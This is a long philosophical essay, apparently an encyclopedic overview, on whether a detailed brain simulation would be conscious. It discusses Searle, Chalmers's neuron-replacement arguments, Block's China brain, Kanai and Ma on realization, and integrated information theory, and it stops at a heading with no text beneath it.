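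Searle considered a reply involving brain simulation, in which the program copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, he imagined the man operating a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the correct Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. He argued that the pipes would copy the form of the brain's activity but lack "its causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states". An intentional state is one that is about something, such as the belief that it is raining.

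It is hard to know how much to trust this reaction. A man turning one valve a second would need 27 million years to turn one for each of the brain's 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the number used in the earlier computing estimates. Nobody can picture such a system well enough to see what it would lack. The man's failure to understand Chinese is also weak evidence that the system doesn't understand it, because he is only one part of the system. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole arrangement and carry it out in his imagination, and he still would not understand Chinese. But someone who thinks the system understands Chinese will say that it still does when it is inside the man's head.

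Searle accepted that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. He thought it was an empirical question whether other materials could have those powers, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he argued that a program alone could not produce a mind, just as simulating lactation or photosynthesis does not produce milk or sugar.

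This demand is unclear because Searle did not say which causal powers matter. A neuron warms its surroundings, moves charged atoms through its membrane and makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Presumably a thinking machine would not have to do all of this. Some computers might have the necessary power if it is the way the parts influence one another, but not if it is the movement of charged atoms through a membrane.

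### The comparison applied to brains

Kochanski's essay *On Not Simulating a Universe*, which argues against the idea that we might be living in a simulation, opens with the example of an atom bomb. Kochanski defines simulation as calculating what will happen without it actually happening, and says that calculating a bomb's explosion is "cheaper and safer" than setting one off. Kochanski then tossed coins to generate two 80-digit numbers that almost certainly nobody had ever written down, and added them. The sum would have been the same if nobody had worked it out. A simulation is a long series of such calculations, so Kochanski argued that running it makes no difference to the people inside it. On this argument, if they have experiences, they have them even if the program is never run and stays on a disc.

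People who believe in simulated minds do not have to accept the awkward conclusion that a program stored on a disc has a mind. According to computational functionalism, a mind requires a machine that actually performs the computation, and a program on a disc performs none, even though the results it would give are already fixed.

A commenter on *Will brains be downloaded? Of course not*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, writes that nobody puts a computer in a cave a mile underground before simulating an atomic explosion. Yet people who hope to upload their minds, the commenter says, assume that a simulated brain is in effect a brain.

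Researchers still use comparisons like this. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) cites Searle and adds that even a perfect simulation of a kidney does not filter blood. That is true, but a dialysis machine filters blood without any kidney tissue. The example therefore counts against simulated kidneys but not artificial ones, which agrees with what Searle said about machines.

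Bekkers and Ciaunica have another argument that does not depend on kidneys. They hold that experience is a fundamental part of reality, and that an individual subject exists only where a living system keeps producing its own parts and its own boundary. A program that calculated this process would not be carrying it out. Their theory therefore gives a reason to deny that a simulated brain is conscious, but anyone who rejects the theory will need more than the kidney example to reach that conclusion.

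### What happens inside the hardware

Claus Beisbart's *Are We Sims?* (2014) examines what a computer physically has in common with the system it simulates. The question arose from Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. That argument assumes that a computer simulating a brain in enough detail would be conscious.

Take a simulation with no randomness that prints the state of the model brain after every step. Some physical state of the computer causes each printout. Call these computer states c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and call the brain states that the printouts describe b₁, b₂, b₃. If the simulation is accurate, the two sequences match:

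c₁ → c₂ → c₃
b₁ → b₂ → b₃

Each b stands for a group of brain states that the model cannot distinguish. The computer and the brain therefore share the order in which their overall states follow each other. But Beisbart calls this similarity "extremely thin" because it does not extend to how the parts interact.

In a dendrite, current flows directly from one stretch to the next, and every stretch changes at the same time. An ordinary computer simulating this fetches two stored voltages, subtracts one from the other, multiplies the result by a conductance and writes a new number to memory. The immediate causes of that number are the contents of a few registers (small stores inside the processor) and the program's instructions, which correspond to nothing in the brain. The computer may also store the same neuron's voltage in different places at different times.

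Beisbart then poses a dilemma. Suppose only certain brain states involve experience. The corresponding computer states are a highly artificial group in physical terms, and no simple physical description of the chips would pick them out. It would be strange if belonging to this group decided whether a machine was conscious. But if only the natural physical properties of the hardware count, a computer that simulates a brain is not importantly different from one that simulates a galaxy, so either both are conscious or neither is.

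This is a better argument than the comparison with a bomb, because it is about what computers do. Its weakness is its reliance on the idea of a natural property. Running a particular program also looks like a contrived property when described in terms of transistors, yet it greatly affects what the machine does. The stored numbers also depend on each other in roughly the same way as the voltages in a brain. If an engineer changes the voltage stored for one compartment, the voltages of neighbouring compartments change at the next step, while those in unconnected neurons do not. Beisbart could reply that these effects pass through a shared processor, but it is not obvious why that would matter for experience.

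Beisbart limits the argument to general-purpose computers, excluding special hardware with circuits connected like neurons, which might resemble a brain much more closely. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* discusses such hardware and uses consciousness as a standard example of something critics think a machine could have only by duplicating the brain's causal powers.

### The missing premise

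Written out in full, the argument from the bomb is:

1. A simulated explosion represents a release of energy without releasing that energy.
2. Therefore a simulation can represent a property without having it.
3. Consciousness is one of the properties that a simulation represents without having.
4. Therefore a simulated brain is not conscious.

The first two lines are correct. They refute the view that a simulated brain must be conscious because a simulation has every property of the thing it simulates. Simulating something does not in general produce it, so anyone who believes a simulated brain would be conscious has to give a further reason why simulation would be enough in that case.

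But the conclusion depends on line 3, which people who use the comparison often leave unstated, and the bomb example doesn't support it. The example shows that a simulation can lack one property of the thing it simulates, but not which other properties it lacks. Simulations do share some properties with what they simulate, including the order of states that Beisbart identified. A simulated calculator, for example, actually adds.

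Chandaria and colleagues make the same criticism of Searle's version, which they say "simply assumes an answer" to the question in dispute. They describe a simulation as a kind of coarse-graining that keeps a system's mathematical relations and discards its material. A phenomenon survives simulation only if it depends on those relations alone. Someone who already believes that consciousness depends on biological material will find the bomb a good comparison, but it gives a computational functionalist no reason to change their mind.

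Searle anticipated the objection that brains and computers both process information, while fires and rainstorms do not. He replied that "information processing" is ambiguous. Computers do not do it if it requires understanding what the information means, and thermostats and rainstorms do it too if it requires only turning inputs into outputs. His reply shows that appealing to "information processing" cannot prove that a simulated brain has a mind, but it does not show that simulating a mind, like simulating a fire, fails to produce the real thing.

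Adding more examples does not strengthen the comparison much either. A simulation does not produce fire, rain, milk, sugar or filtered blood because each requires particular matter or energy to be in a particular place. Numbers in a computer's memory cannot supply the 6.3 × 10¹³ joules released in a nuclear blast. Nobody has found a conservation law for consciousness or a unit to measure it in. The comparison would be a good one if consciousness turned out to be a physical quantity like heat or an electric field, but showing that would need evidence from neuroscience.

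A simulated explosion is also easier to check than a simulated mind. A pressure gauge next to the computer would show whether the simulated bomb had produced a blast, but no instrument detects experience directly, and a faithful brain simulation with a simulated body would complain of pain just as the original person would. Searle accepted that people would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved exactly like a human, but he thought they should withdraw that judgement if they learned that a program explained everything it did. Yet neuroscientists may one day explain everything people do by the activity of their neurons, and nobody would conclude that people have no minds, so a full explanation of behaviour does not by itself rule out a mind. Searle can answer that we already know brains produce minds, which is true but does not tell us whether programs can.

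### Why more detail makes no difference

An explosion simulation can become more accurate without getting any closer to an explosion. Suppose a finer grid reduces the error in the calculated energy from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, or from 6.3 × 10¹² joules to 6.3 × 10¹¹. The computer still produces no blast. It does produce more heat, because a finer grid requires more arithmetic, but that heat is not part of the explosion being simulated.

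If consciousness is like energy in this respect, neither a network of point neurons nor a model of every molecule would have any experience, though both would calculate what a brain does. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s would only improve the predictions. The description objection, if sound, therefore applies equally to a crude simulation and a perfect one.

Critics therefore cannot strengthen this objection by pointing to astrocytes or organelles that a simulation leaves out. Although Searle complained that the program in the brain simulator reply was "simulating the wrong things about the brain", he also held that no purely formal model could ever be enough, since its only power is to produce its own next stage. On that view, adding ion channels and organelles to the program would not help.

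Better simulations cannot refute the objection either. Even a copy that matched a person's behaviour for years would show only that the calculation was accurate. Detail matters to the question of consciousness only if the missing premise is false. In that case, a finer model might include some of the organisation that experience depends on and that a coarse model leaves out.

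## Properties that a simulation does share with its target

A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers. The main reply to the description objection is that consciousness may be like adding, and unlike a bomb's blast, which a simulation does not produce. If so, a good enough simulation of a brain would have experiences.

### What carries over

Chandaria and colleagues explain that whether a simulation has a property depends on what that property consists of. Adding consists of producing the right number from two others, so gears, circuits and a program that copies the circuits' logic can all do it. A hurricane consists of moving air and water, which a simulation of one leaves out. Chandaria and colleagues also point out that a tikka masala in a computer is not a real tikka masala, but digital currency is real currency.

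A program that simulates a chess player actually plays chess, just as a program that simulates adding actually adds. A chess game is a series of positions that the rules allow, and wooden pieces are only one way of keeping track of them. The program has to choose moves, and it wins if they are good enough.

| Property | Does a simulation have it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | Yes | Getting the right total |
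| Playing chess | Yes | Choosing legal moves in reply to an opponent's |
| Being money | Only if people accept it as payment | The rules and habits of its users |
| Keeping time | Only if the program runs at the right speed | Staying in step with the world outside |
| Soaking a street | No | Water |
| Feeding someone | No | Nutrients |
| Understanding Chinese | Disputed | Disputed |
| Feeling pain | Disputed | Disputed |

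Money and timekeeping depend on organisation, part of which is outside the program. The coins in a simulated economy can't be spent in a real shop, and a simulated clock that runs 400 times too slowly can't be used to tell the real time. If experience similarly depends on how a brain is connected to a body and its surroundings, a simulation would have to include those connections.

Kanai and Ma point out that although simulated water wets nothing outside the computer, it can dissolve simulated salt or make a simulated body float. A critic will answer that nothing in the simulation is really wet. That answer is less convincing for pain, because if a simulated person did feel pain, the pain would be real.

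### Why the calculator doesn't settle the question

Chandaria and colleagues describe the disagreement using three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr. The top level is the task a system performs, such as putting a list of names in order. The middle level is the method, which can differ between two programs that produce the same ordered list. The bottom level is the physical material that carries out the steps. The critical level for consciousness is the highest one that still includes everything consciousness depends on. Behaviourists place it at the task, computational functionalists at the method and biological naturalists at the material.

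A simulation discards the material, so anyone who argues from the hurricane has already placed consciousness at the bottom level.

The reply has the same fault if it stops at the calculator. Written out, it would be:

1. A simulation has those properties of its target that consist in organisation.
2. Consciousness consists in organisation.
3. Therefore a good enough simulation of a brain is conscious.

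Line 2 is the claim that biological naturalists deny, and the calculator example doesn't support it. We can tell that adding consists in organisation because we know what counts as adding and can check any machine's totals, but nobody has a definition of experience that would allow a similar check. Defenders of the reply therefore need a separate argument for line 2, and the best known is about replacing a brain piece by piece.

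### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argued that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's state depends on inputs and on the earlier states of the other parts. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thought that describing a brain at the level of neurons was probably detailed enough.

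The argument starts by supposing the opposite:

1. A silicon copy of someone's brain has the same functional organisation but no experience. Chalmers calls it Robot.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same job. It takes in electrical signals and ions, computes a response, and sends out the signals and ions that the neuron would have sent.
3. They replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, without converting them into chemicals and back.
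4. They continue until no neurons are left. If glia affect the signals, the surgeons replace those too.
5. The person had rich experiences at the start and, as a copy of Robot, has none at the end. Somewhere in between, experience either vanished suddenly or faded away.

Chalmers assumes for his argument that each chip does what the neuron it replaced did, so the person's behaviour never changes. He does not claim that anyone could carry out the replacement.

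If experience vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of vision on and off. Chalmers thought this very unlikely because, under the known fundamental laws of nature, small causes do not produce such jumps. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, caution that this reasoning assumes abrupt changes must have abrupt causes. Near its threshold, for example, a neuron can go from silent to firing with a small increase in input. Chalmers's answer is that the underlying change is still continuous, so intermediate cases exist. But if they occupy a narrow enough range, replacing one neuron at a time could skip them.

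Chalmers illustrated fading with Joe, who is halfway through the operation and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but by hypothesis he sees a washed-out pink and feels only a twinge. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers found this much harder to believe than the alternative, that Joe's experiences never faded and Robot has them too.

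People sometimes make large mistakes about their own experience. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as he did before the operation. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their behaviour changes too.

Searle had imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises they are going blind and tries to say so, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replied that this realisation has nowhere in the brain to occur. The remaining neurons behave exactly as they would have without the replacement, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the patient's horror to the chips.

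This is a good answer to Searle, but it also exposes a weakness in the case of Joe. The chips guarantee that Joe's judgements would be the same whatever he felt, so those judgements are poor evidence that his experiences are intact. Someone who already distrusts what Robot says has little reason to trust Joe. Chalmers relied on the principle that rational, conscious beings are generally right about what they experience, but all the evidence for it comes from creatures with ordinary brains.

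### Switching between two circuits

The fading argument addresses at most whether a copy has any experience. To argue that the copy has the same kind of experience as the original, Chalmers supposed that a person sees red where their silicon copy sees blue. He then considered the stages in between, with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, then 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these steps must make a noticeable difference to the experience.

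Chalmers then imagined a person at the start of such a step. Surgeons install the silicon version of the next tenth as a spare circuit, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control. When somebody flips the switch, the apple on the person's desk goes from looking red to looking blue. Flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance". But both circuits do the same job, so the person notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers found this harder to accept than Joe's mistakes.

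Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, did not find it absurd that a person could fail to notice such a change in experience. If the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same before and after the switch, introspection might well miss a real change. Chalmers had called the scenario implausible rather than contradictory, so the two disagree about how reliable introspection is when its inputs are the same in both cases.

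Chalmers added that if material matters to experience, our experiences might be shifting all the time, since the molecules in our brains are constantly changing. This point is weaker, because a biological naturalist can reply that the body replaces proteins with more proteins and that the cells stay alive throughout.

Performing the operation would not settle the matter either. If function is preserved, as the argument assumes, the subject will report the same shade of red whether or not the colour changes. So the constant report that Chalmers expected to give, and thought would be hard to dispute, would not show that the colour had stayed the same.

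### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Chirimuuta rejects the premise because she thinks only a near-duplicate of a neuron could match its inputs and outputs exactly. In the chapter *Revisiting the Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness* of *The Brain Abstracted*, she argues that people find the chips plausible because they are used to simple models of neurons, in which everything except signalling counts as support. She suggests elsewhere that consciousness may depend on the brain being made of living, metabolising cells, but she does not rule out a conscious machine built from living material.

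One reply is that the argument only needs the chip to be possible in principle. If engineers lack the skill to build it, nothing follows about what experience depends on. Chalmers also considered the case in which silicon could never do what neurons do. No silicon system would then have the brain's organisation, so a principle about systems with the same organisation would not apply to them. Mogensen likewise notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if every possible conscious system had to be made of neurons, glia and similar cells.

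"In principle" has to mean that the laws of nature allow it, though, because Chalmers's conclusion is about what happens under those laws. Chirimuuta claims that the actual laws rule it out. She doesn't object to conscious machines in imaginary worlds with different laws, because nobody can upload their mind there. If she is right, Chalmers's principle could still be true, but it wouldn't help anyone build a conscious computer.

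The evidence so far does not show that she is right. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a silicon circuit from 1991 that responds to a steady current with much the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. It also describes an organic device from 2020 that researchers connected directly to living cells, and whose strength changed in response to dopamine the cells released. *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* (Santora, 2020) reports on a silicon chip a quarter of the size of a postage stamp that works much like a live neuron. All of these reproduce only part of what a neuron does, and the chip Santora describes is too large to fit in a neuron's place.

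But the argument does not need a perfect match. As with a whole simulated brain, a chip whose errors stayed below the neuron's own noise would not change anything the person could reliably do or say. The chip would still have to handle slow chemical signals as well as spikes. Chirimuuta has shown that replacing a neuron would be far harder than Chalmers's description suggests, but not that a law of nature forbids it.

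### From many chips to one processor

Even if the argument succeeds, it ends with 86 billion chips wired together like neurons. A brain simulation on an ordinary computer is a different kind of machine, in which far fewer processors update a large table of numbers.

Chalmers tried to close this gap with another series of small steps. He imagined replacing each neuron with a tiny person following instructions. One person then takes over the work of two, keeping written records of both neurons' states, and this repeats until a single person is left with a vast set of records. Chalmers thought that if the records preserve the brain's causal organisation, the system has experiences, though the person does not share them. The same steps would turn 86 billion chips into one processor and its memory.

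Behaviour also stays the same during these steps, provided that the single processor left at the end is fast enough. To do the work of 86 billion chips, it would have to be 86 billion times as fast as each of them. If it were slower and connected to an ordinary body, the person couldn't be expected to behave normally. Chalmers suggested slowing the rest of the system to match, and conceded that this leaves open whether speed itself affects experience.

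The merging steps are easier to object to than the earlier ones because merging two chips removes a connection, whereas replacing a neuron with a chip changes only the material. Before merging, the chips act on each other directly and at the same time. Afterwards, the stored numbers affect each other only when a processor reads one and writes another. Under Chalmers's definition this makes no difference, since each number still depends on the earlier ones in the right way. Supporters of integrated information theory, and others who think that experience depends on direct physical connections, have a reason to expect merging to change experience even if replacing neurons with chips did not.

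### Four ways to resemble a brain

Kanai and Ma try to say exactly what a computer would have to share with a brain. They distinguish four relations between a machine and its target, several of which can be called "simulation".

In external simulation, an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the target's. A climate model simulates a storm in this sense because people read some of its numbers as pressures and others as temperatures. Implementing a computation is stricter, because the machine's physical states must change in step with the computation's states for every input in the relevant range.

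Intrinsic realization adds that the states must be real divisions in the machine. Each one has to affect what the machine does next, so that altering it from outside alters what follows. This condition is meant to exclude matches that depend only on an observer's choice of code. With enough freedom in that choice, an observer could match a rock's warming and cooling to the steps of almost any calculation, but the match would fail as soon as somebody disturbed the rock.

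Duplication also requires the same physical make-up, at whatever level matters. A brain grown from living neurons might duplicate another brain, but a computer could at most realize that brain's organisation. Kanai and Ma hold that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it depends on intrinsic realization, so external simulation is not enough and duplication is unnecessary.

One of their conditions for a real division resembles the earlier test for coarse-graining, which allows averaging over molecules if the averages predict each other.

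### Three machines with the same output

Kanai and Ma illustrate these relations with a system so small that nobody thinks it is conscious. It has two stored bits, x and y, and receives an input bit, u, at each step. It updates them by the rule

x′ = y, y′ = x XOR u,

where XOR (exclusive-or) gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. The output is x.

Suppose both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0. The last row of the table shows what happens if an engineer holds y at 1 from time 1 onwards.

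| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input u | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output x with y held at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A recurrent machine has one register for x and one for y, and overwrites both at each step. If the engineer holds the y register at 1, the output changes to the bottom row. Setting x instead, or reading both registers together, also gives the results the rule predicts. Kanai and Ma count this machine as a realization of the system.

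An unfolded circuit has a separate component for each bit at each time. Four steps take ten components, x₀ to x₄ and y₀ to y₄, and signals only move forward. The circuit gives the same output as the recurrent machine for any four inputs, but it has no single component for y. With these inputs, holding y₂ at 1 is enough to get the bottom row, because y₁ and y₃ are already 1. To match the recurrent machine for all inputs, the engineer has to hold y₁, y₂ and y₃ separately.

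A lookup table lists the output for every possible series of inputs. It needs 16 rows for four inputs and more than a million for twenty. It also gives the right output every time, but no part of it corresponds to y. Changing an entry in the table changes the output for only one series of inputs, whereas changing y in the original system can affect every later output.

Tests that vary only the inputs cannot distinguish these three machines from one another, but they can distinguish them from a recording that replays 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 regardless of input. If the third input is 1 instead of 0, the three machines output 0 at time 4, while the recording still outputs 1.

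A biophysical brain simulation is closest to the recurrent machine. It stores and repeatedly updates a voltage for each compartment, and a researcher can hold that voltage fixed, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with a real axon, and watch the effects spread. But the match may fail in places. The human-scale simulation on LineShine could regenerate each neuron's synapses from a random-number seed instead of storing them. A researcher could not then weaken one synapse by changing one stored number, so the program would probably not realize the brain's organisation at the level of single synapses.

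A processor that does one thing at a time also needs extra storage. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1 with an input of 0, the correct next state is x = 1 and y = 0. If the processor overwrites x first and then uses the new x to calculate y, it gets y = 1. It therefore has to keep a copy of the old x, which corresponds to nothing in the original system. Its registers also match the target only at the end of each step. Kanai and Ma call it a substantive question whether an ordinary stored-program computer can realize a brain's organisation, and they leave it open.

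It is also unclear why holding y in one place should matter for experience. A program could write each new set of voltages to fresh memory and never erase the old ones, which would make its memory look much more like the unfolded circuit. It would be surprising if this change decided whether anyone was in pain. Kanai and Ma say only that a theory of consciousness might require a persistent component, and that one could not tell from behaviour alone whether a machine had one.

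### A conditional result

Kanai and Ma prove that if a conscious property depends only on a system's intrinsic organisation, then a machine that realizes the organisation of a conscious brain has that property too. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from these definitions.

No machine will match a brain exactly, so the argument also has an approximate version. Suppose a difference in organisation never changes experience by more than L times its size. Then if the machine's organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε, their experiences differ by less than Lε. Nobody knows how to measure either difference, or whether L is small. If tiny molecular differences could greatly change what a person feels, the simulation would have to include the molecules.

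The result assumes that consciousness depends on organisation, so it does not prove line 2 of the reply. Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing the right scale. A computer has organisation at the level of its transistors and at the level of its simulated neurons, and both levels may meet Kanai and Ma's conditions. Their mathematics so far covers only systems that move between a finite number of states in separate steps, without randomness, whereas brains are continuous and noisy.

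Kanai and Ma demand that critics name the missing structure, which is fair when a critic offers only the comparison with a bomb. But critics can also fairly ask why organisation should be enough, and the theorem doesn't show why.

### The population of China

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block described a case that still makes many people doubt the reply. He imagined the people of China, connected by radio, each doing the job of a neuron and together reproducing the functional organisation of a brain. If organisation is enough for experience, the population as a whole would have a mind in addition to those of its members, and it might have a headache while every person in China felt fine. Block found this hard to believe, and most people agree when they first hear of it.

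A comment on the forum post *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* points out that China's 1.4 billion people are too few to play the human brain's more than 80 billion neurons one each, but that they could simulate a smaller animal's brain. For a human brain, each person would have to handle about 61 neurons and 614,000 synapses. If every synapse carried one spike a second and each person could deal with one message a second, the country would need about a week to simulate one second of brain activity. These numbers don't affect Block's point, but they make a first reaction to the case harder to trust, as with Searle's water pipes.

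Chalmers gave the usual answer, that it seems just as strange for 100 billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. Kanai and Ma add that many bizarre systems would lack the brain's internal organisation. If such a system did have that organisation, they argue, its strangeness would be no reason to deny that it has experience.

These answers show that Block's case does not refute the reply, but they give no reason to think that the population would have experiences. Each of us knows from our own case that brains produce experience, and we have no comparable evidence about countries.

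The replacement argument is supposed to supply the missing reason. Chalmers pointed out that people with radios could replace neurons one at a time, just as chips could, so anyone who accepts the argument for chips has to accept it for the population of China or explain the difference. But a critic who is more certain that the population feels nothing than that Joe is right about his headache can reason in the other direction and conclude that experience must fade during the replacement.

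## Physical properties a digital computer might lack

Someone who is sure that the population of China would feel nothing still has to explain what it lacks. Seth accepts that a computer can simulate any mechanism, at least approximately, but argues that this guarantees consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness. To turn that doubt into an argument, a critic has to identify a property that experience depends on and that running a program does not supply. Critics have proposed metabolism, electromagnetic fields, continuous change and a certain causal structure in the hardware. Some also argue that computation is not a real physical property.

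### Walls and rocks that compute

In 1990 Searle argued that nothing computes unless somebody interprets it as computing. He said that so many molecules move in the wall behind him that some pattern of their movements must match the steps of WordStar, a word processor of the time, and in that sense the wall is running WordStar. If computation depends on an observer in this way, it cannot explain consciousness, because a person in pain is in pain whether or not anyone interprets their brain as computing.

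Hilary Putnam had published a general method two years earlier. Suppose a rock warms in the sun and its temperature at five moments is 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees. An observer can read these temperatures as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the output of the two-bit system in the previous section, by calling 20.0, 20.1 and 20.3 degrees "0" and the other two "1". With these labels, the rock goes through the right states in the right order. The same method works for any sequence, as long as the rock is never in exactly the same state twice.

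Chalmers answered that a system implements a computation only if, as well as matching the actual sequence of states, it would have gone through the right states with different inputs or from a different starting point. The two-bit system outputs 0 at the end if its third input is 1, while the rock has no input. Chalmers found that this condition is too weak for very simple abstract machines, which any object with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial can match. He therefore required each part of the computation's state to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with those parts influencing one another in the right way. Kanai and Ma add that these states must be real divisions in the machine.

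These conditions rule out nearly all accidental matches. The rule for the two-bit system fixes the next state in eight situations (four states, each with two possible inputs). A physical system with four states that followed a random rule would have a 1 in 65,536 (4⁸) chance of matching in all eight. Trying all 24 ways of labelling the states would improve the odds to no better than 1 in 2,700. For a system of ten bits, the odds are worse than 1 in 10³⁵⁰⁰, even after trying every labelling of its 1,024 states. A real wall has far more physical states to group, but the groups would still have to behave correctly when somebody disturbed the wall.

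### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) gives a newer version of the argument that does not rely on walls. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from the fact that physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, while computation uses a finite set of symbols. Somebody has to divide the continuous range into symbols and decide what they mean. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker and argues that it must already have experiences. If so, computation presupposes experience and cannot produce it. The voltages in a computer have the same effects whatever they stand for, so on this view the program can imitate a conscious being's behaviour but cannot be conscious.

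This is partly right, because a circuit's physical properties don't always determine which function it computes. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the circuit computes "and". If high means 0 and low means 1, the same circuit computes "or", because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

A computer's circuits separate voltages into two levels whether or not anyone calls them 0 and 1. A logic gate pushes a slightly low voltage down and a slightly high one up, so small errors disappear at each stage. Neurons do something similar when a smoothly varying voltage either triggers a spike or fails to. Swapping the labels also doesn't change how the components affect one another, and it makes no difference under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation.

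Lerchner can reply that two stable voltages are not symbols until they mean something, but the same is true of spikes. If a brain's spikes get their meaning from their connections to eyes, muscles and other spikes, a simulated brain controlling a robot would have corresponding connections. Critics also object that the argument risks settling the question by definition, because it assumes that having concepts requires experience. The human mapmaker is presumably a brain, or part of one, and Lerchner needs to explain why a machine could not do the same job.

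Lerchner allows that a nonliving, artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its "specific physical constitution", not its program. On this view, adding ion channels or organelles to a simulation would not make it conscious. Lerchner's position leaves open which physical constitution is required, and the other proposals are attempts to identify it.

### Integrated information theory

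Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, starts from the features of experience and infers what its physical basis must be like. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, list five features that they think every experience has: it exists for its own subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. On this theory, an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of a physical system with corresponding features. That structure is the full pattern of ways in which the system's parts constrain each other's past and future states.

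The quantity φ_s measures whether a system is a single whole. It is roughly the amount of the system's influence over itself that would disappear if the system were cut at its weakest point. Suppose each of two units copies the other's last state. Cutting the connections between them removes all their influence on each other, so φ_s is above zero. If each unit copies only itself, a cut between them changes nothing and φ_s is zero. It is also zero if the first unit affects the second but the second never affects the first, because the missing return connection is the weakest point.

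The set of units with the highest φ_s is called a complex, and only complexes have experiences. A second quantity, Φ, adds up the contributions of all the causes and effects within a complex, including their overlaps. It is supposed to measure how much consciousness there is.

Two machines can behave identically and still differ in φ_s. Each of the two machines below has two bits, x and y, and repeats a cycle of four states.

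| Time | Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | x′ = y, y′ = not x | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 |
| Counter | x′ = x XOR y, y′ = not y | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 00 |

In the loop, each bit depends on the other. In the counter, x depends on y, but y depends only on itself, so the counter's φ_s is zero. If each machine has a lamp that lights in the last state of its cycle, nobody watching the lamps could tell the machines apart.

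*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives a similar example with three machines that take inputs. They behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but Φ is 21.01 in one and 3.64 in another, and the third is not a single system. The loop and the counter match state for state, as Sandberg and Bostrom required of an emulation, so under IIT even a strict emulation could lack the original's experience.

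### A computer that simulates four logic gates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a tiny but complete computer and compared it with the system of four logic gates it was simulating. The computer keeps the state of the four gates in data registers and the rules for updating them in program registers. A selector circuit combines the two to find the next state. A buffer holds this state until a clock lets it replace the old one.

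| | Four-gate system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| Is the whole a complex? | Yes | No, φ_s = 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The simulation is perfect, since both systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely. But the computer breaks up into small complexes because its separate parts influence each other only through a few central components. Treating groups of its gates as larger units did not restore the missing structure. When the researchers had the computer simulate a different four-unit system with a substantially different structure, the computer's own structure stayed much the same. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) concludes that such a computer is an aggregate of "dust" with no existence of its own as a whole.

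Findlay and colleagues infer that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour without having the person's experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". The "possibly" is sensible, because their computer works differently from a real brain simulator. It looks up each next state in stored rules that cover all 16 states of its target. The same method would need 2³⁰⁰ rows for 300 neurons that are each on or off, so a real brain simulator instead calculates each compartment's state from its neighbours. Marshall and colleagues expect the bottlenecks to remain however large the computer becomes. This is plausible for standard processors, but nobody has calculated φ_s for a machine that runs a biophysical simulation.

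The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch had drawn the same conclusion about brain simulation in *Consciousness* (2014). They compared consciousness to mass, and argued that a simulated brain lacks the causal power consciousness requires, just as a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer. Unlike the comparison with a bomb, this one comes with a definition of the missing property and a way to calculate it for small systems.

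### Evidence for the theory and the unfolding argument

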